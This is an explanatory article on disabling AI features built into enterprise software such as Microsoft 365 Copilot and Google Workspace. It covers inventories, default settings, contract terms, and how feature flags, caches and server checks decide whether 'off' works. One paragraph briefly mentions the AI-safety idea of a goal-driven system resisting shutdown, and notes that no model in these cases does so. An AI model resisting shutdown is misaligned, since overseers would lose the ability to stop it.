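# Turning Off AI Features Built into Enterprise Software

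## What it means to turn off an AI feature

Business software now often includes artificial intelligence (AI). Email programs offer to summarise messages, recruiting systems rank applicants, customer databases score sales prospects, and dispatch systems recommend which crew to send. An embedded AI feature is an AI function delivered inside software that an organisation bought for another purpose. Software companies often make these features default-on, meaning active for every customer until someone turns them off. Turning a feature off can have several different outcomes, and in some of them the AI keeps working.

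In Microsoft Word, for example, users can remove the icon for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, from the ribbon, the strip of buttons across the top of the window. This doesn't turn Copilot off, and Microsoft warns on its support page that users can still reach it in other ways, such as the shortcut menu. To turn it off, a user has to clear the "Enable Copilot" box, which applies to only one app on one device. Someone who clears it in Word on a laptop still has Copilot in Excel on that laptop and in Word on a second computer. The web and phone versions of Word don't have this box.

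Those instructions are for people who sign in with a personal Microsoft account. In a workplace or university, someone else has to do part of the work. Purdue University's *How to Remove Copilot from Microsoft 365 Apps* tells support staff to add the user's account to a group whose policy unpins Copilot's chat function, which can take up to 24 hours. Meanwhile, the user must take at least one of several steps, which include clearing the box and removing the ribbon button. According to Microsoft, removing the button alone does not turn anything off.

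### Four parties and the path of one request

Four parties can affect whether an embedded AI feature runs. The user is the person at the screen. The administrator is the customer's employee who can change settings for the whole tenant, the customer's separate space inside a cloud service. The vendor is the company that sells and runs the software. The model provider is the company whose AI model the feature calls, which may also be the vendor. Google is both when Gmail calls Gemini, Google's own model. Microsoft also uses models from outside companies, including Anthropic. It engages these companies as "AI subprocessors", contractors that handle customers' data on Microsoft's behalf and under its terms.

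A user of Outlook, Microsoft's email program, can summarize a long thread by selecting ["Summary by Copilot"](#) at the top of it.

According to Microsoft, the user then sees a short text above the messages, with numbered citations that lead to individual emails. Almost everything between the request and the summary happens on the vendor's servers. The app sends the request to an orchestrator, a program that coordinates the remaining steps. Copilot then adds material to the request, which is called grounding. For a summary, it adds the email thread. For a broader question, it adds whatever it finds through Microsoft Graph, the service that gives access to the tenant's mail, files and chats. Microsoft says this search is limited to what the user may already open. The expanded request goes to a large language model, which writes the summary. Each run of a model on an input is called an inference.

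Before returning an answer, Copilot makes further look-ups in Graph and runs security, compliance and privacy checks on the text, according to Microsoft's training material. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, Copilot Chat, the general chat version of the assistant, also stores the request and the answer in Exchange, Microsoft's mail service, before showing the user anything. This lets auditors and lawyers search them later.

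Each party can break this chain at a different point. The user can decline to click. The administrator can withdraw the user's access, and the vendor's software then checks a licence record (an entitlement) or a stored setting (a feature flag) and does not proceed. The administrator may need to change more than one setting, because the same button can be enabled in two ways. Microsoft (2025) told customers that Outlook would have a Summarize button for people without a paid Copilot licence, on by default for those who had Copilot Chat enabled and pinned. An administrator who removes the paid licence but leaves Chat unchanged may therefore leave a working Summarize button.

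An administrator can also block a particular model provider. A single setting disables Anthropic's models for a tenant, though Microsoft cautions that some features may disappear as a result. The vendor can also make changes that affect every customer at once. On 1 May 2026 Microsoft retired an older setting for using Anthropic's models, and tenants that had not enabled the newer one lost those models and the features that relied on them. Similarly, if a model provider stopped answering a vendor's requests, all the vendor's customers would be affected at once unless the vendor could send the requests to another model.

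The four positions are far from equal, because the user and the administrator operate switches that the vendor designed and that take effect on machines the vendor runs. Most of what the customer can observe directly is on the screen.

### Five results that "off" can describe

It helps to have separate words for what a switch achieves:

- **Hidden:** the button or icon is gone from the screen.
- **Blocked:** the user cannot start the feature from a particular place.
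- **Withheld:** the feature runs, but certain data are out of its reach.
- **Stopped:** no inference takes place on the organisation's data.
- **Cleared:** the outputs, indexes and logs that the feature produced are gone, or nothing uses them any more.

This provisional order, created for this discussion rather than taken from a vendor or standard, runs from what the user sees to what the vendor stores. Later items do not necessarily include earlier ones. For example, an administrator can delete logs while the feature keeps running, and a button can stay on the screen after the vendor has cut off the model behind it.

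Removing the Copilot icon from Word is a clear example of hiding a feature. In Google's office suite, Workspace, blocking a feature in one place may achieve little. Administrators on certain editions can turn off Gemini in Drive and Docs, where an organisation keeps its files. Users can then no longer use Gemini there, but Google gives the example of a user who opens Gmail and asks Gemini about a spreadsheet stored in Drive. This still works because the block applies to the app where the user asks, not to the file.

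Another approach is to withhold data from the AI. In April 2026 Google launched Workspace Intelligence, a system that searches a customer's mail, files, calendars and chats so that Gemini can use them in its answers. Administrators can turn each source on or off, according to Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026). If they turn off Drive, Gemini no longer searches it. Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features* states that Gemini will still read a file that the user names and consider the document that the user has open. The change may take up to 48 hours, and it does not apply to the separate Gemini app. Turning off a source therefore stops Gemini from searching it by itself, but does not prevent all AI processing of the files in it.

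Most people who ask for a feature to be turned off presumably want inference to stop, which is the hardest result to confirm from outside. A missing button does not show that data have stopped flowing to the model or to a third party. Justin Henkel, the chief information security officer of the software company SolarWinds, argues in TechTarget's *What businesses really need from an AI off switch* that customers should verify that those flows have stopped.

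An AI setting can also stop only some of the processing. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) gave administrators a setting for models that OpenAI runs on its own infrastructure. The setting was initially off and was due to turn on automatically for eligible tenants on 24 July unless the administrator had chosen "No users". That choice prevents inference at OpenAI but doesn't affect the OpenAI models that Microsoft runs through its own Azure service. Microsoft planned to offer the same new model, GPT-5.6, through both services. Choosing "No users" is therefore useful to a company concerned about which firms receive its data, but changes very little for one that wants no AI reading its mail.

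Removing the data an AI feature has produced is another separate task. Microsoft maintains a semantic index for Copilot customers, which represents documents as vectors, or lists of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. This lets a search for praise find an email that says "thrilled". Microsoft treats the index as part of ordinary search in Microsoft 365 and states that customers cannot disable it. An administrator can exclude a document site from the index only by also removing it from ordinary search results. Software usually computes such vectors with a machine-learning model. If Microsoft's does, the indexing is itself inference on a strict reading, and it happens again whenever someone edits an indexed document.

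Logs are deleted on a separate schedule. Microsoft keeps copies of Copilot requests and answers in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them. Even if an administrator orders deletion after one day, Microsoft says that permanent deletion could take 16 days. That total includes the one day of retention, up to seven days before a periodic job moves the message to a holding folder, at least one day there, and up to seven more before the job deletes it. A legal hold on the mailbox suspends deletion.

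Microsoft's descriptions of whether it keeps summaries are hard to reconcile. In its 2025 notice about the Summarize button, Microsoft said it would not permanently keep a summary unless the user saved it, but its privacy documentation for Copilot Chat, which produces those summaries, describes logging every request and answer. An administrator can check by searching the mailbox with legal-discovery tools, which Microsoft recommends over relying on what the chat window still shows.

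### Assistants, scores and agents

Copilot and Gemini are mainly generative assistants, which produce text or other content, usually when a user asks for it. Removing every way to ask therefore stops most of the inference. Predictive scoring and agents need other measures because both can run when nobody is using the software.

A predictive score is a number that a model attaches to a record, such as the likelihood that a sales prospect will buy. After a customer decides to turn scoring off, the model can continue to train and the scores can remain on the records. In Dynamics 365 Sales, Microsoft's software for sales teams, a scoring model can retrain automatically, and Microsoft's *Manage duplicate lead scoring models* tells administrators to make sure this option is off before they delete the model. HubSpot, a vendor of marketing and sales software, offers scores whose criteria and points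 come from an AI model trained on the customer's own contacts (*Build contact lead scores with AI*). When a customer turns a score off, each record keeps its last known value, according to HubSpot's *Edit, turn off, or delete lead scores*.

A salesperson who opens a record months later may thus act on a score that is months out of date. HubSpot has an automatic action that resets engagement scores to zero, but it works only while the score is on. A customer who turns the score off before resetting it would have to delete both the score and the field that holds it, or find another way to empty the field.

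Agents carry out several steps and change records or send messages by themselves. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, for instance, uses Anthropic's models to perform tasks across Outlook, Teams, Word, Excel and the company's file-storage services. A person, a schedule or another agent can start an agent. In Entra, Microsoft's service for managing identities and sign-ins, one policy keeps people from signing in to agents or triggering them, but Microsoft notes that it doesn't affect autonomous activity or traffic between agents. Another policy denies credentials to agents that act on a user's behalf. To block every agent in the tenant, an administrator has to enforce three policies together.

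Simpler controls exist for individual agents. An administrator can block an agent across the organisation through Microsoft's registry of agents. Salesforce, which sells customer management software, has a command called *agent deactivate* that makes an agent unavailable to users. Developers must also use this command before they edit an agent's topics or actions, so an agent that looks switched off may only be down temporarily for maintenance. None of these controls reverses what an agent has already done, such as sending a message. If an agent is stopped halfway through a task, someone has to find out which records it had already changed.

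### Partial shutdownability

Partial shutdownability means that an organisation can stop some of the AI functions in a system it uses but not others. For example, a Copilot customer can take the assistant away from its staff but cannot disable the semantic index.

In the cases above, the obstacles to turning off an AI feature lie in product design, contracts and dependencies, meaning the things that need the feature, its output or its settings to work. No model in these cases does anything to stay on. The term is therefore unrelated to shutdown resistance in AI safety, where theorists have long asked whether a system that pursues a goal might try to stop people from switching it off, since it could not reach the goal once off.

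Vendors decide whether a product has a switch for an AI feature and who can use it. Customers on Google's Workspace Essentials Starter plan have no administrator's console, so they cannot control which data sources Workspace Intelligence uses. A switch that exists now may also be gone next year unless the contract requires the vendor to keep it. Robert Kirk, who runs the consultancy InterGen Data, pointed out to TechTarget that a vendor can remove or rename a setting in a later release without breaking its agreement with the customer. A written commitment about the customer's data would still apply after that release.

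Dependencies make an AI feature more disruptive to turn off, even though the option remains. Users whose copy of Word lacks the "Enable Copilot" box can turn Copilot off through a broader privacy setting, but that setting also removes text predictions and the automatic image descriptions that blind readers rely on. In a more drastic example from Kirk, a large broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities, had added a language-processing platform to its existing system for reviewing emails. The platform went beyond the list of words and phrases that employees had spent months approving, and flagged millions of items, far more than the staff could read. The company shut the system down. According to Kirk, nothing prevented it from doing so, but people still had to review the emails because they might contain violations.

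## Finding embedded AI features and securing the right to refuse them

Administrators can turn off only the AI features they know about, and many of those features arrived without anyone in the organisation choosing them.

### How AI enters approved software

Before buying business software, an organisation usually checks how the product handles sensitive information and which outside companies can see it. That check doesn't cover AI features that vendors add through updates, sometimes long after the purchase. According to TechTarget, an update can change how the software handles data or bring in a company that nobody assessed. Justin Henkel of the software vendor SolarWinds told TechTarget that a new AI function can "quietly create exposure inside a product a customer already vetted and trusts".

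A vendor can also change the model behind a feature that customers already use. In January 2026 Microsoft began enabling Anthropic's Claude models by default for some features of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Berry (2026), in *Data Risks*, warned that this could cause problems for companies with regulatory obligations or rules about where their data may go. Microsoft's data-protection terms covered Anthropic as a subprocessor, but the data still went to Anthropic's data centres, most of them in Amazon's and Google's clouds. A company that had contracted only with Microsoft could therefore have its documents on other companies' machines.

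Risk managers call this fourth-party risk. The vendor is the customer's third party, and the vendor's supplier is the fourth. The customer normally has no contract with that supplier, so it has to go through the vendor to give instructions or demand records.

A February 2026 Ernst & Young poll of 500 US technology and business executives, cited by TechTarget, found that 52% of department-level AI initiatives ran without formal approval or oversight. Those initiatives at least have someone in the department who started them and can answer questions about them, whereas an AI feature that comes with a software update has no such person until the organisation appoints one.

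### Building the inventory

The first step is to list the products the organisation uses, with the edition or licence of each, since a product's AI features often vary by price tier. Invoices and sign-in records are better sources than memory. The list should include phones, tablets and laptops, which have their own AI features.

The next step is to read each vendor's release notices and list of subcontractors. Vendors announce new features in release notices but don't always call them AI. A notice about "lead scoring", for example, may describe a feature that uses a model. The subcontractors are the companies that handle customers' data for the vendor. A new name on the list may be the clearest sign that the vendor has moved an existing feature to another company's model.

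Even together, these documents may not reveal which model a feature uses. In September 2026 the Swiss Parliament announced a pilot of its own AI assistant, PIA, which the telecoms company Swisscom runs. Parliament promised users a choice of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but did not name them. *Welche Sprachmodelle stecken hinter der neuen "KI" für das Bundesparlament?* (Fichter, 2026) reports that when Fichter asked, the Parliamentary Services named two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, one from Google and one from the French company Mistral AI.

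Swisscom runs all four in Switzerland, so the developers need not receive any data, and a list of data recipients could leave them out. An inventory should therefore record both the company that developed a model and the company that runs it. A customer needs to know the operator to find out where its data goes, and the developer to assess how the model behaves.

The third step is to record each feature's model provider, the data it reads, its default state, the available switch and the person responsible.

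Finding out what data a feature reads can take work. The University of Zurich (UZH) has done part of this work for Copilot. UZH's *Microsoft Copilot* describes two versions that the university approves. Everyone may use the free Copilot Chat with public and internal data. Employees can also get the paid Microsoft 365 Copilot for 18 Swiss francs a month and use it with confidential data.

Those categories are rules for people and don't describe which files the software can reach. UZH's leaflet *Merkblatt ZI Copilot* states that neither version can open files on a server outside SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage service, or files on a laptop that the user has not synchronised with OneDrive, its personal file storage. However, users of the free version can upload individual files, which may include confidential ones regardless of the rules. An inventory therefore needs to record both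 the rule and the technical limit.

Organisations should check a feature's default state in their own tenant, because it can vary by region. According to schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a consultant's guide for European customers, Anthropic's models are off by default in the EU, the UK and the European Free Trade Association countries, which include Switzerland. The guide still recommends checking, which is sensible because a colleague may have turned them on.

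The inventory's entry for the switch should name the exact control and where to find it. *Disabling Copilot Chat and Work IQ Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a control for Copilot Chat that lets an administrator restrict the Copilot app to chosen users or groups. The responsible person should have the authority to decide whether the organisation uses the feature, and a contact who can change the setting.

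The table below shows a completed row for Copilot Chat at an imaginary Swiss university, with the row's columns listed from top to bottom. The settings, job title and date are invented, and the rest comes from the sources in the right-hand column.

| Column | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Copilot Chat, free version, in Microsoft 365 | UZH |
| Model provider | OpenAI develops the models and Microsoft runs them. Anthropic's models are off. The setting for models on OpenAI's own servers is "No users". | schneider.im; the university's own settings |
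| Data read | Requests, files that users upload, and email threads that users summarise in Outlook | UZH; Microsoft's 2025 notice about Outlook |
| Data permitted | Public and internal | UZH |
| Default state | On | Asböck |
| Available switch | Microsoft 365 admin center: restrict the Copilot app to chosen users or groups | Asböck |
| Responsible person | Head of collaboration software | The university's decision |
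| Last checked | 1 December 2026 | The university's own settings |

The Outlook entry shows why one document is rarely enough. Microsoft's 2025 notice promised users of the free version a Summarize button in Outlook. UZH describes that version as lacking full integration into Microsoft 365's applications, so someone who read only UZH's description might conclude that it doesn't work with email at all.

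Inventory rows also go out of date. On 10 April 2026, Derbyshire County Council's *Changes to Copilot Chat* told staff at the English council that people with Copilot Chat would lose Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote from 15 April. A row written in March that listed those four programs would have been wrong by mid-April. In November, Microsoft limited the use of Copilot by customers without a dedicated subscription. According to Swiss IT Magazine's *Microsoft schränkt Copilot-Nutzung für Kunden ohne KI-Abo ein*, Microsoft did not disclose the limits because they may change. An inventory can therefore record only that the limits exist.

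### Copilot Chat in the Swiss Parliament

Earlier in 2026, Copilot Chat's default state became a political issue in Switzerland. Asböck, a Microsoft 365 blogger, notes that its activation "without explicit control" was a topic for the Swiss Parliament, and links to a report in the newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*. In its headline, the newspaper accused Microsoft of refitting Parliament's computers on its own authority and raised the subject of confidential documents being used to train American AI.

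If Microsoft turned the feature on and nobody in Parliament had agreed to it, the complaint about authority needs little further proof. The concern about training needs much more evidence, both that confidential documents reached a model and that a company then trained on them. Turning on a chat feature does not show either.

It is also unclear how easily Parliament's administrators could have refused Copilot Chat. In September, Asböck said that Microsoft "now" allows it to be disabled for everyone, which suggests that administrators could not turn it off as completely when it first appeared.

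Turning off Copilot Chat would not have stopped members of Parliament from sending documents to other AI services. Fichter had heard of National Council members uploading committee papers to ChatGPT or Claude, for example to translate them. The Parliamentary Services told Fichter that they set no rules on this because members are free to decide how they exercise their mandate.

This use of outside chatbots also led the National Council's security policy committee to call for a domestic alternative, an assistant built on an open-source model and run on Swiss infrastructure. In its reasons, which datenrecht.ch reproduces, the committee mentioned that several members already used chatbots such as ChatGPT. Nine committee members wanted to reject the motion. PIA followed in autumn 2026 as a pilot of about a year, with a budget of up to 150,000 francs. Members may use it for documents classified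 up to "internal", but not for confidential or secret ones.

According to Netzwoche's *KI-Assistentin "Pia" zieht ins Parlament ein* (2026), PIA is meant to supplement rather than replace other AI tools. Introducing this locally run assistant therefore doesn't settle what should happen to Copilot Chat on the same computers. Parliament's administration also adopted a leaflet on responsible AI use. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's account of AI in the Swiss Parliament describes a system whose users can switch off AI generation completely and read only the source documents. The IPU contrasts this with business tools that might aim for high adoption.

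In February 2026, the European Parliament turned off AI features, including writing tools and virtual assistants, on lawmakers' tablets and other work devices. According to Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears*, which draws on internal messages that Politico had seen, the Parliament's IT staff had concluded that they could not guarantee where data would end up, because some functions, such as email summaries, used servers outside the device. The measure was temporary and precautionary. Nobody had reported any actual harm, according to OECD's *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The IT staff treated not knowing where data would go as reason enough to turn the features off, which is a useful rule for any feature whose "data read" entry in the inventory is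 still blank.

### How screen design promotes AI features

Companies can use screen layout, as well as default settings, to put AI in front of people who did not ask for it. In *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) studied how technology companies redesigned familiar software to encourage the use of AI. Over four months from September 2024, they collected 90 screenshots and descriptions of changes in 53 software and app interfaces. These came from programs they used themselves, from colleagues, friends and family, from social media, and from open calls on Mastodon. They included only software that had previously worked without generative AI, and only features that the company presented as AI.

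The researchers sorted the examples by strategy and gave each strategy a tag, such as "takes up space" or "unremovable". They then reviewed the whole collection to check that they could apply the tags reliably. Finally, they compared their strategies with an existing classification of deceptive design patterns, which are interface designs that limit people's ability to decide for themselves.

The researchers found two broad strategies for promoting AI features. One gives these features an advantage over the rest of the program through prominent placement, special treatment, interference with other uses, or activation by default. In Notion, a notes and project program, AI took up nearly a third of the toolbar. Adobe's Acrobat Reader offered the same assistant in both side toolbars, in the menu bar, in pop-up hints, and whenever a user selected text. Snapchat kept its assistant at the top of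 the conversation list and did not let users remove it, while ordinary conversations moved down the list when unused.

In the other strategy, companies used design to present AI as magic or as a helpful assistant. The researchers believe this hides AI's technical weaknesses and makes it harder to resist.

Opting out was much harder to notice. Users of the social network X had to go through five steps to stop the company from training AI on their personal data.

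These examples show that the patterns exist, but not how common they are. Beignon and colleagues acknowledge that their collection reflects the programs they use every day, most of them American, so they give no counts or percentages. They did not measure whether the designs changed anyone's behaviour. Their environmental objections to the spread of generative AI also shaped what they looked for, though they do not accuse companies of causing harm on purpose.

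Many of the study's examples come from consumer products, and even those from workplace tools such as Slack and Photoshop concern what the user sees. The largest gap for an organisation is that the study covers little of what an administrator can change for a whole tenant. It is still helpful for an inventory, because five buttons in Acrobat Reader may belong to one feature, and an administrator who removes one may miss the other four. The researchers also suggest that people may click a prominent button out of curiosity or by mistake, so a high number of clicks doesn't show that the customer wanted the feature.

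### The dispute over defaults

The main arguments for turning features on by default are easy access and a uniform product. Most people never open a settings page, so a useful feature that is off by default will reach few of them. This matters most in small organisations, which may have no administrator to turn anything on. It can also matter a great deal to individuals, such as a blind employee who relies on automatic image descriptions and would otherwise have to ask for them. A vendor that gives everyone the same product also has fewer versions to test, document and support.

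Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, expressed the outlook behind this in a 2017 speech that Beignon and colleagues quote. He said that in an "AI-first world" Google was "rethinking all our products" and using AI to solve users' problems. Pichai was not discussing defaults or consent, but on this view AI is part of the product, and adding it needs no more permission than improving a spelling checker. The comparison fails when a new feature sends data to a company that did not receive it before.

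Critics focus on that difference. Aelin Golsarry, president of the consultancy AAG Consulting, told TechTarget that AI in business software should be opt-in because it can change how a product processes data, who can access that data and what risks the customer takes on. For Golsarry, a customer who asks how to turn AI off may have skipped an earlier question, "Who had the authority to turn it on?" Jeet Pattanaik, whose company Glokal AI sells AI to businesses, expects vendors to treat AI functions as a separate class of software change, with its own notice and approval process. Both have a commercial interest in this area, though the change Pattanaik expects would add work for vendors like Glokal AI.

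Microsoft's practice weakens the argument for uniform defaults. It turned Anthropic's models on by default for many customers but left them off in the EU, the UK and the EFTA countries. A vendor that can vary a default by region can presumably vary it by customer, although each variation takes work to maintain.

Easy access is a stronger argument for enabling features by default, but it applies only while the vendor keeps them available. Microsoft removed Copilot from four Office programs for Copilot Chat users in April 2026, and in November it limited use for customers without a subscription. Organisations that had let their staff come to rely on the free features had little say in either their introduction or their removal.

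The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Golsarry's demand for consent applies to AI that changes how data is handled or increases the customer's risk, so some features could still be on by default. It would be reasonable for a feature to wait for the customer's approval if it sends data to a new company, reads data that the product did not read before, or acts without a person asking it to. Other features could be on by default with an off switch. Vendors would no doubt argue about which features need approval. For example, an assistant that searches files the user may already open stays within the user's permissions, but it may read many files that the product did not read before.

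### What a contract can secure

A customer that wants this kind of consent has to get it in the contract, because a setting controls only the product as it is now. The consultants, vendors and security officer TechTarget interviewed recommend several terms, but TechTarget gives no figures on how often vendors accept them.

The most basic clause requires the vendor to give notice a fixed time before a new AI function or model provider goes live. Settings can't replace this notice, because administrators can't turn off a feature they don't know about. Google's Workspace Intelligence went live within one to three days of its announcement, and its settings are slow to take effect, so even an administrator who acted at once might have been too late. Thirty days would leave time to read the documentation, update the inventory and change the setting. The clause should also require notice before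 the vendor removes features or places new limits on their use.

A clause requiring prior approval keeps a new AI feature off until the customer agrees. If the vendor only has to give notice, the feature usually comes on when the customer doesn't respond, as with Microsoft's July 2026 setting for models on OpenAI's own servers. An approval clause would prevent a new data flow from starting while the administrator is on holiday.

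A right to disablement requires the vendor to keep a working off switch throughout the contract. Robert Kirk, whose consultancy sells AI-driven predictions, lists it among the terms customers can request. Without it, customers may have to block network traffic or restrict the connections between programs. TechTarget calls such measures workarounds, since the customer has to find and maintain them. The contract should define "off" carefully. If it means no inference on the customer's data, the vendor can't comply just by hiding a button. The parties should also agree whether the customer keeps the product's other functions, and at what price.

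Turning off an AI feature may stop new data from reaching a model, but it does not retrieve data already sent. Contractual limits on data use continue to apply to data the vendor already has. They can forbid the vendor to train models on that data, restrict which companies receive it, and specify the countries where those companies may process it. Because the customer has no contract with the model provider, the vendor must also promise to impose the same limits on its suppliers. Otherwise, the limits may bind only the vendor.

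Audit rights give the customer evidence of whether a feature was off in the past. A settings page shows only whether it is off today, and an investigator may need to know whether it was off months ago. Kirk advises customers to look for a history of changes, signs that inference traffic is still leaving their systems, and written statements from the vendor covering the period in question. Pattanaik reports that legally binding versions of such statements are beginning to appear in procurement. Customers still have to take the vendor's word, but a false statement gives them a legal claim, which a misleading label on a settings page may not.

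Protection at renewal matters because that is when the vendor can replace all the other terms. It may offer the same product with AI included, at a higher price and without its earlier promises, to a customer that would need a year to move its data elsewhere. Beignon and colleagues list justifying price increases among the benefits companies gain from adopting AI. A renewal clause can carry the existing AI terms into the next contract, or require the vendor to disclose changes early enough for the customer to look for an alternative.

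A firm that buys twenty licences online accepts the vendor's standard terms and probably can't negotiate additions such as its own approval or audit rights. It can still check those terms for limits on AI training and data sharing, subscribe to notices of new releases and subcontractor changes, and save a dated copy of each. It can also choose a short contract over a discounted long one, so it can leave if the vendor adds something unacceptable.

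Buying together gives organizations more bargaining power. The University of Lausanne (UNIL) provides Copilot Chat to its whole community under the CASA-EES contract. According to UNIL's *Microsoft Copilot* (2026), it is the only generative language model available to everyone there, because the negotiated terms meet the university's legal and security requirements. A small school or charity could not start such negotiations by itself, but it may be able to buy through a consortium or a public framework agreement. Public bodies can also write their conditions into a tender before choosing a vendor. The Swiss Parliament could do this if it keeps an assistant after the PIA pilot, since it plans to procure a permanent one by tender.

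## How an off switch works inside cloud software

A contract can oblige a vendor to keep a working off switch, but how the vendor's engineers build it determines what it stops and how soon. In cloud software, the switch is usually a value in a database that programs on many machines have to check before they run the AI function. A program that skips this check, or relies on an old copy of the value, will keep running the function after someone turns it off.

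### Five checks before an inference

When an employee clicks a button to summarise an email thread, the vendor's software may make five checks before it sends the thread to a model. First, it checks the entitlement, which is whether the employee's licence includes the function. Microsoft divides its licences into parts called service plans. Second, the software checks the tenant policy, which is the administrator's choice for the whole organisation. Third, it checks for any policy that applies to the employee's group or to that employee alone. Fourth, it checks the feature flag, which the vendor controls and its engineers use to release a function gradually or withdraw it quickly. Finally, it checks the employee's own setting.

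In simplified code:

```
function may_run(user, feature):
    if not licence_includes(user, feature):          return NO
    if tenant_policy(user.tenant, feature) is OFF:   return NO
    if group_or_user_policy(user, feature) is OFF:   return NO
    if feature_flag(feature, user) is OFF:           return NO
    if own_setting(user, feature) is OFF:            return NO
    return YES
```

Real products merge or reorder some of these steps. In this version each check can only block the feature, so their order doesn't matter and a single "off" disables it. An administrator who sees a feature disappear therefore can't be sure that the tenant policy removed it. The vendor may have turned off its own flag, and the feature could return when the vendor turns that flag back on.

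The order of checks matters when a check can also grant access. LaunchDarkly sells a feature-flag service to software companies, and its *Flag evaluation rules in server-side SDKs* gives the order its code follows. If the flag is off, every user gets the value the developers chose for "off". If the flag is on, the code checks whether the flag depends on other flags, then looks for the user on lists of named individuals, then tries more general rules, and finally uses a default. It stops at the first match. Suppose a vendor put a customer's employee on a list of named testers and later wrote a rule turning the feature off for that customer. The employee would still have the feature, because the code reaches the list before the rule.

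Developers can also release a feature to a percentage of users. LaunchDarkly's code joins the flag's name, a fixed string called a salt and the user's identifier, then uses a hash function to turn the combined text into a random-looking number between 0 and 1. In a 10% release, users whose number is below 0.1 get the feature. Each user's number stays the same, so the feature doesn't come and go from day to day. But one employee may have the feature while a colleague with the same licence and policies doesn't, so an administrator who finds no AI in one account can't assume the others lack it.

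Turning a flag off doesn't always turn the feature off. If the developers haven't chosen a value for "off", LaunchDarkly returns the fallback value written into the program, which may be "on". Cloudflare's flag service has a similar problem. According to Cloudflare's *Targeting rules*, a disabled flag ignores all its rules and returns its default value. If that default is "on", disabling the flag gives the feature to everyone, including users whom a rule had excluded.

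### Checking on the screen and on the server

The vendor also has to decide where the software makes these checks. In the following design, only the app on the employee's laptop makes them:

```
# In the app
if may_run(user, "summary"):
    show_summary_button()

# On the vendor's server
function summarise(user, thread):
    return model.run(thread)
```

When the administrator turns summaries off, the button disappears, but the server will still summarise a thread for any signed-in user whose request reaches it. That request could come from an old version of the app on a phone, from an agent, or from a script that uses the vendor's API, the interface through which programs send each other requests. The vendor can close these routes by repeating the check on the server:

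```
function summarise(user, thread):
    if not may_run(user, "summary"):
        return "Your organisation has turned this off"
    return model.run(thread)
```

The check in the app is still worth keeping, since it spares people a button that does nothing.

A server check covers only the requests that pass through it. If an overnight job prepares summaries by calling the model directly, that job needs its own check. The safest place for the check is immediately in front of the model, because every request passes through that point.

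Uninstalling one program usually removes only one of the ways to reach an AI feature. In *How to disable Copilot in Microsoft 365 for an organization?*, Bereket (2026) described uninstalling the separate Copilot app from an organisation's Windows computers and finding that Copilot still appeared inside Word and Excel.

Vendors' descriptions can be true but misleading. LaunchDarkly's code for apps on users' devices gets flag values from LaunchDarkly's servers, so a vendor using it could truthfully say that a server evaluates its flags. But the app still has to apply those values, and an outdated or modified app may not. Customers can avoid this confusion by asking which machine rejects the request when the feature is off.

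### When the flag service is unreachable

Checking a central database for every request would slow programs down, so they keep local copies of settings, called caches. These copies also let programs keep running when the central service fails. According to LaunchDarkly, a program already running during an outage keeps using the last flag values it received. A program that starts during the outage may have no stored values, in which case it uses the fallback in its code.

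Developers have to choose that fallback in advance. LaunchDarkly's *Choosing Fallback Values* uses the term "fail closed" for a feature that goes off when flag data are missing and "fail open" for one that comes on for everybody. The difference in the code is one word:

```
variation("email-summary", false)   # no flag data: feature off
variation("email-summary", true)    # no flag data: feature on
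```

LaunchDarkly recommends failing closed (off) for new features and failing open (on) for features that have been stable and available to everyone for a while. This is sensible for its example, a cache that keeps a program fast, because losing the cache would hurt every user at once. But a default-on AI feature also soon becomes stable and available to everyone. If the vendor follows the advice and stores customers' refusals only in the flag service, an outage could turn the feature on for customers who had refused it. The vendor could instead store each refusal in the tenant's own record and use that as the fallback, since LaunchDarkly allows for fallbacks that depend on the user or on another source.

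The effects of an outage can outlast it. LaunchDarkly's *Web application unavailable and flag delivery evaluations have elevated failure rate* (2026) records that on 10 July 2026 the company lost both the web application in which customers change flags and part of the network that delivers the values. Both recovered the same day. But some programs that had tried to connect during a period of about two and a half hours received authorisation errors and stopped trying, with log messages that included "giving up permanently". LaunchDarkly (2026) warned that these programs might receive no flag updates until someone restarted them, and it didn't close the incident until 29 July. An engineer who turned a feature off on 11 July could have seen "off" in the web application while an affected server kept using an older value or the fallback.

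### How long a change takes

Even when everything works, a change takes time to reach every machine, and this propagation delay varies widely between products. A customer's new security rule reaches 90% of Cloudflare's servers within seconds, according to the company's *Code Orange* (2025). Changes in Google's admin console take a few minutes for most customers with fewer than 1,000 seats, but Google warns that some changes take up to 24 hours.

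Microsoft's Office apps check for certain policies every 90 minutes if the user is in a group that already has a policy, and every 24 hours otherwise. The longer wait therefore applies when an administrator writes a first policy to turn something off, because the users weren't yet in such a group when their apps last checked. An earlier version of Microsoft's page said that apps apply new policies only after a restart, so leaving Word open all week could extend the delay. Administrators can look up a user's current interval in the server's reply to the app.

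An off switch can take so long to take effect that it seems broken. An administrator named Bereket made five separate changes to turn off Copilot, found it "still fully functional", and asked for help on Microsoft's forum. Copilot was gone about 24 hours after those changes, although Bereket had changed nothing else. By then nobody could tell which of the five had worked. An administrator who didn't wait might have reversed the right change before it took effect.

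Background jobs add to the delay. A job that summarises a year of customer calls may check the setting once, at the start, and then run the model thousands of times. Turning the feature off doesn't affect a job that has already checked the setting.

These delays can add up. In a hypothetical product, servers cache the setting for 1 hour, apps refresh their copy every 24 hours, and jobs run for up to 2 hours. Only the apps check the setting before starting a job. An administrator turns the feature off at noon on Monday, just after a server has refreshed its cache, so that server keeps sending the old value until 1 p.m. Just before 1 p.m., an employee's app refreshes its copy, receives "on", and keeps that value until almost 1 p.m. on Tuesday. In the last minute, the employee starts a 2-hour job. Its last inference ends at about 3 p.m. on Tuesday, about 27 hours after the administrator turned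 the feature off.

The vendor can shorten this considerably by moving the check, without making any of the caches faster:

| Where the software checks the setting | Calculation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| In the app, when a job starts | 1 + 24 + 2 | 27 hours |
| On the server, when a job starts | 1 + 2 | 3 hours |
| On the server, before each inference | 1 + the length of one inference | Just over 1 hour |

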